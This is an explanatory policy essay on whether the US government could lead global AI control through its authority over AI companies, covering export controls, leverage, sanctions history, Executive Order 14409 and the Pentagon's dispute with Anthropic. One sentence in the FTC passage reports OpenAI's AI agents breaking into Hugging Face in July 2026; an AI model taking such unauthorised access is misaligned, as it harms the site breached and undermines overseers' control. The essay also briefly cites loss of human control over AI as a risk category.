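# Whether One Government Could Lead Global AI Control Through Its Authority over AI Companies

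## The claim, and the companies and governments it concerns

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest come from a handful of American firms, all under the authority of one government. Some people conclude that the US government could set limits on AI for the whole world. It could bind its own companies by law and use other countries' need for what those companies sell to obtain the same limits elsewhere. The result would be global AI control, meaning enforceable limits on developing and using the most capable AI that hold in every country able to build it.

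Two kinds of government matter to the argument. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters or legal seat. A host government is that of a foreign country where the company sells products, employs people or runs data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one home government and dozens of host governments.

### Three versions of the claim

People who make this claim may mean direct reach, leverage or example, and these need different evidence.

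The simplest way for one government to lead global AI control is to regulate the companies under its own authority. The main developers are under one government, so its laws can cover most of the field without any foreign government's agreement. If Congress required an outside safety test before any American company released a frontier model, users in Nairobi and Oslo would also get models that had passed it. Developers in other countries would carry on as before.

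Leverage is the ability to get another government or firm to do something by offering or withholding what it needs. Here the home government tells others that they will keep access to its companies' products if they accept limits on AI. In June 2026, after the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, The Economist argued that Washington had in effect gained the power to decide who gets the most important technology of the day, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект став новим важелем впливу США у світі* (2026). This comes close to the claim, but deciding who gets a product falls short of obtaining limits in exchange for it. The summary also describes American allies rethinking their dependence on American technology.

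Leading by example means that other countries copy the home country's rules because the rules look good or come ready-made. Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead* (2023) argued that without a comprehensive AI law of its own, the United States could not offer the world a model and kept responding to European rules. Leading this way does not depend on authority over AI companies. The European Union hosts no frontier developer, yet its AI Act of 2024 gave regulators the category of "general-purpose AI", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction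 outside the EU placed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Some of that convergence may be copying and some may be coincidence, but jurisdictions seem to adopt shared vocabulary more readily than binding duties.

So only direct reach and leverage depend on a government's authority over its AI companies. A country with good rules but no AI industry could lead by example just as well.

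### The developers and their home governments

The United States is the usual candidate for leader because of the companies that have their headquarters there. These were the leading developers in late 2026, with the names of their main model families:

| Home country | Developers |
|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), xAI (Grok) |
| China | DeepSeek (DeepSeek), Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), Xiaomi (MiMo) |
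| France | Mistral AI (Mistral) |

The list could include fewer American companies and many more Chinese ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while in China ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families.

Rankings support the American claim. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that scores models on a composite of nine evaluations, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places, with Google next. On Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Google and Meta held the first four places in the third week of November and no Chinese model made the top twenty, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure what users like, which is only loosely related to what a model can do. Epoch AI, a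 research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

The American lead is smaller when measured by number of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. By Epoch AI's count, the United States developed over half of all known large-scale models and China a quarter. The US government's direct reach therefore looks nearly complete if only the very best models are dangerous, but it covers not much more than half of models if those some months behind can do the same harm. Which is true depends on the risk in question, and much of the disagreement about American power over AI comes from different answers to this question.

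France is a borderline case. Schwab and colleagues leave it off their list of frontier countries, along with Canada. They use a threshold from Californian law, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has reached by outside estimates. The threshold is stricter than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10<sup>24</sup>), Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (a speculative 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (also speculative) are all well below it.

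China is the second candidate. Its government has authority over more capable developers than any government except the American one, and it has shown more interest in international rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a diplomatic campaign that included a UN meeting in May 2026. In September, China's ambassador told the Security Council that states should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date" (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026). But Chinese companies have published many of their best models for anyone to download, so Beijing has less to withhold. The number of Chinese companies also makes them harder to steer than three or four American firms.

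Smaller states also have power over AI when they are home to a chokepoint, a supplier that others depend on and cannot soon replace. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures virtually every leading AI chip, according to BestHub, a website that summarised Stanford's report. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that America's need for such resources gives its allies leverage over Washington. An American president who wants to withhold chips from the world needs some cooperation from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

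### Chips, weights and hosted access

A home government can withhold three things, and they behave very differently.

Chips supply compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. A government can stop future shipments with an export control, a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without a licence. It cannot call back chips that customers already own, so the pressure builds slowly and falls mostly on people who want to build AI. Foreign developers can also rent chips in data centres, many of which have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, judges that authority over those operators may be Washington's most far-reaching lever after chip export controls, but that Washington would probably have to negotiate its claims to that authority with the countries where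 the data centres are located.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run and alter the model without its developer's help. Because weights are a file that can be copied, a government has to act before they leave the company. Once a developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, nobody can recall them.

Most customers of American AI companies buy hosted access. The model stays on the servers of its maker or a cloud company, customers use it over the internet, and the maker can cut them off in minutes and reconnect them as quickly. Two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Withdrawing hosted access is the fastest of these measures, but also the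 easiest to work around where a rival sells something nearly as good, because customers can subscribe to the rival's service instead.

Control over chips therefore mainly affects who can build advanced AI, control over hosted access mainly affects who can use it, and control over model weights affects both. Chips should matter most for limiting development.

### Grounds for authority

Jurisdiction is the legal reach of a state's authority. International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules for someone from the power to enforce them, and the gap between the two is large. American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a guide for American judges, lists five grounds on which a state may make rules. Territory and nationality matter most for AI companies, along with effects, which the guide lists under territory:

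- Territory. A state governs what happens inside its borders. A Norwegian tourist who speeds in Italy gets an Italian fine.
- Nationality. A state may govern its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States taxes Americans who live abroad.
- Effects. A state may claim authority over conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. If foreign manufacturers meet in a foreign hotel to fix the price of goods they sell to Americans, American competition law applies to them.

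The United States treats a company as its national because of where it is incorporated, where it mainly does business, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic qualify on both grounds, and they do most of their work in the United States. Host governments also have good claims to jurisdiction. The EU requires American technology firms that want access to its market to follow its data protection law, and Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, classes this as using territorial jurisdiction to change what companies do worldwide. He also notes that the grounds for jurisdiction have no formal hierarchy, so two governments can lawfully make incompatible demands of the same company.

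A government can mostly enforce its laws only on its own territory. American officers may not investigate in another country without its consent, and American courts may not seize property there to satisfy a judgment. Washington could argue that American law applies to a model built in Hangzhou because the model has effects in Ohio, and it might be right, but it could not send an inspector without China's consent and would have to bargain for what it wanted.

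### Safety and national advantage

Control for safety aims to reduce harm from AI wherever the harm arises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks), malfunctions (including loss of human control over a system) and systemic effects such as job losses. Control for national advantage aims to keep one country's AI ahead of its rivals'. Both kinds of control use the same tools, so an export control that can stop a reckless developer from training a dangerous model can also be used to block a careful competitor.

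A government seeking advantage succeeds once its rival is cut off, but one seeking safety would rather not carry out its threat, because it wants the other side to accept limits and keep buying. It also has to impose limits on its own companies, which a government seeking only advantage has little reason to do.

Statements from Washington in September 2026 put heavy emphasis on keeping an advantage in AI. After meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to cooperate more closely on AI because the United States was "leading by a lot", The Irish Times reported. He had already told the United Nations that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". Others, such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, want AI development paced so that safeguards can keep up, but also want democracies to stay ahead of China, as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes. It is hard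 to predict which aim would take priority when the two conflict.

### The argument in five links

Direct reach requires only the first of the five links below, while leverage requires all five. The links may hold against some countries but not others.

1. Authority over the firm. The home government can make the company obey, in practice as well as in law. In June 2026 OpenAI held back the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to, Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, reported. Against this, Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that most of the insight into what the models can do sits inside the companies, so the government relies on the firms it is supposed to direct.

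2. Ability to withhold the product. An order to the company has to keep the product out of foreign hands. This works for hosted models and for chips not yet shipped. It does not work for published weights.

3. Foreign dependence. The other country must need the product and have no substitute soon. Europe looks dependent: by The Economist's estimate, in InternetUA's summary, the United States has about 15 times its computing resources for AI. China looks less so. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

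4. A credible conditional offer. The other government must believe that it will keep access if it accepts the limits and lose access if it refuses. A home government that might cut it off anyway has made no real offer. Nor has one that would never follow through because its companies need the sales. And somebody in the home government has to want to make the offer, which in September 2026 the White House did not.

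5. A concession that the home government can check. Suppose a country promises not to train models above a certain size. Unless outsiders can see its data centres or test its models, the home government has traded access for a promise. More than 20 national leaders, following Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, asked UN members in September 2026 to explore an international institution that could "enable verification".

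## Why authority at home might become power abroad

### The case for leading from strength

The mildest version of the argument involves no pressure on other countries. Brookings's 2023 essay describes American regulation as "a precursor to more effective U.S. leadership on international AI governance". It followed a Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that governments agree on a common approach to licensing and auditing AI models. Nobody at the hearing or in the essay suggested withholding ChatGPT from other countries.

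One worry was that domestic rules would let China take the lead. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that the American lead was large enough to leave time for guardrails, even if they slowed innovation somewhat. Its argument relied partly on export controls, which it expected to all but guarantee that China could not get the chips for the next generation of AI systems. But Chinese developers have trained several generations since then, and by Epoch AI's measure they are about seven months behind.

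Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes a far more ambitious case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly everything, would squeeze decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then give as large an advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, when it lost 292 soldiers and killed between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqi soldiers. He thinks a treaty between equals would collapse, because either side could break out of it quickly and each would fear that the other was about to. He places his remaining hope in an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead. The United States, he writes, must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

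As a precedent, he cites Washington's offer to help countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits on weapons, an offer backed by American military power. He also values a lead because it gives the leader time to spare. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure it controls its systems, which a country two months ahead probably can't do. In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

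This is the strongest form of the case because it explains why a country might accept limits it would otherwise refuse. It would share in the benefits if it joined, and it would have no hope of winning if it stayed out. But the power here comes mostly from military superiority. Authority over AI companies is only a means to that superiority, and a government could have complete authority over its companies without having the lead. Aschenbrenner himself doubts that the lead will last. He argues in the same chapter that China can build power stations faster than the United States, can probably make adequate chips in large numbers, and can steal what it lacks from poorly guarded American companies.

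The nuclear precedent must also be applied with care. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace*, a study of the American programme that Eisenhower launched in 1953, identifies key challenges in adapting it to advanced AI and suggests a broader approach to non-proliferation. One difficulty is that help with peaceful technology can also spread dangerous technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. A home government that rewarded cooperative countries with model weights would run a similar risk. Hosted access looks safer because the giver keeps the model.

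By October 2026 the government project had not appeared, and the American developers were still separate private companies. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds it odd that Aschenbrenner professes great faith in the private sector and a few pages later wants the state to absorb its leading AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which examines safeguards for such a project, describes a private industry under "very little government oversight". Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required companies that train large models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

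Official statements since then have mostly used "leadership" to mean being ahead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance called the United States "the leader in AI" and promised to keep it there. Knight (2025), in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration*, counted 20 mentions of "America" in Vance's speech and one of "collaboration", and noted that the American delegation refused to sign the summit's joint statement. Knight, who had advised the US AI Safety Institute, also wants American leadership but thinks it impossible without allies. Among other measures, she recommends more American open-weight models so that developing countries do not all adopt Chinese ones. That would probably increase American influence, but the United States would lose any power to cut those countries off from the models.

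People who worry mainly about safety come closer to the claim, though they tend to rely on several governments. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The team argues that if some countries stayed out, a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect their projects. Other proposals, such as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would offer chips to countries that accept safety rules.

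All of these proposals for limits on AI, even the mildest, assume that the home government is willing to constrain its own companies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this, drawing on scholars of international political economy who argue that states often gain more by relying on powerful companies than by restraining them. If American influence abroad depends on the success of OpenAI and Anthropic, a president has a reason to constrain them less at home.

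### Dependence and hubs

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. He had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Bulgaria did more than half of its foreign trade with Germany, while Germany did less than 2 percent of its trade with Bulgaria. Ending that trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so German officials could get favours without making explicit threats. Hirschman argued that this kind of influence grows with how much the weaker country gains from the trade and how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. He added that trade creates interest groups, such as exporters, who press their own government to stay on good terms with the stronger country. If all of a country's software firms had built their products on Claude,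 they would probably lobby their government in the same way.

Hirschman's theory is about pairs of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the study of economic power to networks that many countries share. Its leading example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did. Banks joined because other banks had joined, and a bank that wanted to leave would have had to persuade the others to leave too. Many networks grow this way until most traffic runs through a few hubs, which businesses build to save money and governments later discover they can use to exert power.

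A government that controls a hub can do two things with it:

- Cut others off. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. It covers the power to penalise those who use the hub as well as the power to exclude them.
- Watch what passes through. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. American intelligence agencies made great use of it by collecting foreigners' data from American internet companies.

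Farrell and Newman also argue that a government needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and the laws and agencies to use that jurisdiction. The EU had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could use SWIFT against others only when its member states agreed unanimously. The United States had most of the internet's hubs, and its agencies could watch the traffic. But it had no institutions for ordering internet companies to cut other countries out, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

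The United States clearly meets the jurisdiction condition for hosted AI models. The worldwide shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests that it also has at least some of the necessary institutions.

It is less clear whether frontier AI has hubs in Farrell and Newman's sense. They point out that oil is hard to weaponise because the market has too many sellers for a single point of control. Hosted models are less interchangeable than oil, but customers do not have to switch together as banks would. A hospital in Tallinn can replace an American model with a Chinese one on its own. Drezner (2020) adds in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that hubs are fragile where new inventions can easily displace them and sturdier where entry takes huge fixed investment. Developers replace their best models every few months, while a chip factory takes years and many billions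 of dollars to build. Chips therefore look like a hub, and hosted models look more like German trade with Bulgaria. Drezner notes that countries can escape dependence on one partner, as in that trade, more easily than dependence on a network.

The panopticon effect deserves more attention in AI than it gets. A company that hosts a model can often see what its customers ask of it. A home government with access to those records could learn that someone abroad was trying to design a pathogen. That may be more useful for safety than the ability to cut off a whole country's access to the model. The government could also read a friendly government's draft budget if officials there had used the model to work on it. Foreign governments know this kind of surveillance is possible because Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance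 in 2013. This gives them a reason to run models on their own machines.

### When a threat works

Some simple arithmetic helps to show which countries would give way. Suppose the home government demands a concession and threatens to end access. The target compares the expected loss from refusing with the cost of agreeing, and gives way if

p × L × T > C

Here p is the probability that the home government ends access if the target refuses. L is the target's monthly loss, measured against the best substitute it can get. T is the number of months until the target has its own replacement, and C is the loss it would take from making the concession.

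The table illustrates this with two imaginary countries and invented numbers. The small ally has no frontier developer, and its companies and hospitals use American hosted models. The home government wants the ally to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The rival has its own developers, and the home government wants the rival to cap the size of their training runs.

| | Small ally | Rival with its own developers |
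|---|---|---|
| Probability of denial (p) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Monthly loss (L) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Months to replacement (T) | 30 | 10 |
| Expected loss from refusing | $1.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Cost of the concession (C) | $0.5 billion | $100 billion |
| Decision | Gives way | Refuses |

The rival faces the larger expected loss but still refuses, because the home government demands so much more of it. A cap on training would require the rival to give up the chance to overtake the United States, which might be worth almost anything to a government that believes Aschenbrenner. The rival would refuse even if denial were certain or a replacement took three years. The threat could still secure a smaller concession, such as a promise to report serious AI accidents.

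A better substitute could change the ally's decision. If a Chinese open-weight model became good enough to reduce the ally's monthly loss to $50 million, its expected loss would fall to $450 million, and it would refuse. The formula also overstates the loss if the substitute improves steadily, since the monthly loss would then shrink to zero over the 30 months. That would cut the original expected loss by about half, to $900 million, and the ally would still give way.

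The home government's reliability matters as much as its toughness. The condition assumes that a country that agrees will keep its access. Suppose the ally sees a 25 percent chance of losing access even if it agrees, perhaps because of an unrelated quarrel. Refusing then raises the risk by only five percentage points, to 30 percent, so the expected loss from refusing drops to $300 million and the ally keeps the inspectors out. An American president who cuts off allies unpredictably therefore weakens his own threats, even though everyone believes he will carry them out.

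Real governments do not calculate like this, and C is especially hard to estimate. It includes pride, domestic politics, and the fear that giving way once will lead to further demands.

### How often economic pressure has worked

The best-known count of economic sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They scored each case from one to four on how far the government imposing sanctions got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, and called the case a success if the two scores multiplied to nine or more. By this measure, about a third of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 succeeded. In the 2007 edition, which covers more cases, sanctions worked about half the time when the aim was a modest change of policy and less than a third of the time when it was to weaken a country's military. Getting an ally to accept inspections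 in its data centres resembles a modest change of policy, while capping a rival's AI development is much closer to weakening its military.

In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted five. He attributed 18 to the use of force, found no concession in eight, thought that six were not economic sanctions at all and considered three undecidable. That leaves a success rate below 5 percent. The counts differ largely because Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and his colleagues counted cases in which sanctions helped. Pape's figure is more relevant to the claim that control of AI companies would be enough by itself. A government that also had alliances and money to offer might succeed more often.

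Drezner's main finding is that governments are most eager to use sanctions against adversaries, who are the least likely to give way. An adversary expects more conflicts, so it worries that a concession now will weaken it in the next one. Allies expect fewer conflicts and concede more easily, but governments are less eager to threaten them. In the formula above, adversaries have a high p and a very high C.

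A government that controls a hub can act without a coalition, and rivals struggle to offer a replacement network, so it loses little by threatening allies. When Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, for example, he also threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, including those with no presence in the United States. Drezner reports that the threat worked on America's European allies, but that financial sanctions won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela. He concludes that controlling a hub makes a government more likely to try coercion but does not guarantee success.

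These counts leave out most threats that worked without being carried out. Suppose a government threatens 100 targets with sanctions. Fifty give way at once, 20 refuse and the government does nothing, and it imposes sanctions on the other 30, of whom six give way. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 20 percent, although 56 of the 100 targets gave way. The 30 are also the hardest cases, because those targets had already chosen to face sanctions rather than give way. The published rates therefore probably understate how effective threats are.

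Drezner observes that many attempts at coercion fail because potential targets see them coming and protect themselves first. A country that refuses to become dependent is never threatened, so the data also omit it, which makes threats look more effective than they are. We therefore can't reliably estimate how often threats to withhold AI would succeed, though past cases do suggest that they would work better on allies than on China.

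### Escape

The main objection to using this kind of power is that each use teaches others to do without it. Farrell and Newman expect targets, and countries that fear becoming targets, to isolate themselves from the networks or build new ones. They give several examples:

- Before the First World War Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless.
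- In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American suppliers, and the Chinese government seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips as a result.
- After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. This apparently worked, but Drezner reports that it weakened China's power to coerce in the long term.

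Allies may be the greater danger. Farrell and Newman argue that a serious alternative to American networks is most likely to come from Western Europe, which already controls some hubs and could build others. European governments have begun looking for ways to depend less on American AI. The ally in the table could refuse inspectors once it had cut its replacement time from 30 months to eight, and each threat gives it more reason to invest in cutting that time.

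Defenders of the argument can reply that other countries would need years to end their dependence. In 2020, Drezner called the efforts of Russia, China and Europe to move away from the dollar "fitful at best and feeble at worst". If the most dangerous AI systems might arrive within three years and other countries need ten to replace American technology, a home government could sensibly use its leverage now. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, it would have little reason to wait.

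This reply is stronger for chips than for hosted models. A foreign government can't build an advanced chip industry in three years, but its citizens can switch in an afternoon to a model that is seven months behind. The reply also doesn't address what happens when a country stops depending on American technology. If that dependence was its only reason for accepting limits, it may drop them, so the limits would need some other support by then.

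The reply also assumes that the years needed to escape start now. China has been working on escape since at least the ZTE case, and one result is the all-Chinese chips behind Meituan's 2026 model. Most American allies started much later, if at all, so the time the argument relies on is mainly time to put pressure on them.

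## The legal hold a government has over its own AI companies

By December 2026 the US government could cut off foreigners' access to an American AI model within a day, but no federal law required developers to test a model before releasing it. The government's authority over AI companies, the first step in the argument, is therefore uneven. Officials have several ways to stop a product from reaching customers but few ways to tell a company how to develop its next one, and most of those depend on the company's consent.

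### Orders, investigations and state laws

Export licensing is the fastest instrument. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for sending technology abroad. It usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a letter sent to Anthropic in June 2026 took its newest model offline within a day. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, because American law treats giving them controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export"). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told the podcast that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

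The Act covers exports, so BIS cannot use it to stop an American company from training a model or selling it to Americans. In June this limit had little practical effect, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and so shut out everyone, including Americans. The Act also exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue federal agencies. A company challenging a letter in court would have to argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

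The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other orders. It also lets him collect information from industries that matter for defence, and the Biden administration relied on that power when it required developers to report their safety tests. It is less clear whether a president could use the Act to make a developer supply a model without its safeguards. The developer would argue that this was a new product, not one it already sold. Most of the Act's powers also lapse every few years unless Congress renews them.

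The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Reports cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describe an FTC investigation of OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The FTC can demand documents, but it usually has to sue or settle to change what a company does, which can take years. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence under this ban.

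State laws impose the clearest ongoing duties on AI companies. California has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law imposes similar duties from January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies with billions in revenue. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that Illinois regulates AI in hiring, and counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026.

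The federal government has mostly used its power to weaken these state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which federal rules would override conflicting state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

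| Instrument | Who uses it | Legal basis | Speed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licensing | Commerce Department (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act | Same day, by letter | Covers foreign access, not training or sales to Americans |
| Priority orders and information demands | President and agencies | Defense Production Act | Days to months | Doubtful as a way to redesign a product |
| Exclusion from government work | Defense Secretary and other agency heads | Two procurement laws | Days | Leaves private customers alone |
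| Consumer protection cases | FTC | FTC Act, Section 5 | Months to years | Usually follows the harm |
| Safety plans and incident reports | States | State statutes | Fixed dates | Small fines and federal opposition |

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Exclusion from government work has been tested furthest in court. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the company was a "supply chain risk", which allows the government to keep a supplier's products out of its systems and its contractors' work. He issued the formal decision on 3 March.

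He used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the decisions in separate courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, finding that the statute for defence purchases did not support the label and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

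The majority did not require evidence of bad intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic trained Claude and could enforce its restrictions through that training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On free speech, the majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for the company's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

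The California win gives Anthropic little practical relief while the second designation stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as an active requirement, which can mean finding where they use Claude on government work, reporting it and removing it. It is less clear whether these duties cover a contractor's administrative work outside the contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to differ from case to case. The firm also questions how far the court's reasoning extends, since a cloud company that threatened to end a service over unpaid bills might count as a supply chain risk too.

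In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

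The dispute shows that the government can seriously harm an American AI company, but also that a company can withstand considerable pressure. Seven months after the designation, Anthropic was still fighting it rather than accepting the Pentagon's terms. A company with enough private customers can survive losing its government business, but it would have more trouble surviving an export order that covered half the world's users. The case is also a problem for anyone who hopes this authority will serve safety, since the government used it against a company for limiting what its model could do.

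### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

The Trump administration's main policy for testing frontier models is Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June 2026. The White House nearly issued an earlier version in May with a 90-day review period, but withdrew it over fears that it would hold back American AI. The final version shortened the review period to 30 days.

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets up two things. The first is a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping to make a pathogen would apparently not qualify. The second is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can

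- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered one;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The order also bars reading this section as authority for a mandatory licence or approval before release. That restriction applies only to this section, and other clauses preserve agencies' existing powers and prevent anyone from enforcing the order in court. So BIS could send Anthropic its letter ten days later without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have used the restriction as a defence.

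The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. So far, participation looks like the smaller problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have had testing agreements with the government since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. By then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs the tests, had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities.

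CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House finished its AI framework in August. The White House did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who have seen it. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the framework would cover only American developers' top models and exempt cheaper ones. If so, a Chinese model released in the United States would escape review, as would a cheap American model nearly as capable as the best.

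*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who may read the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for any attempt to lead other countries, because an allied government that wants to test an American model before release can't tell from public documents whether the developer may hand it over. An allied government also can't copy the framework's rules without having seen them.

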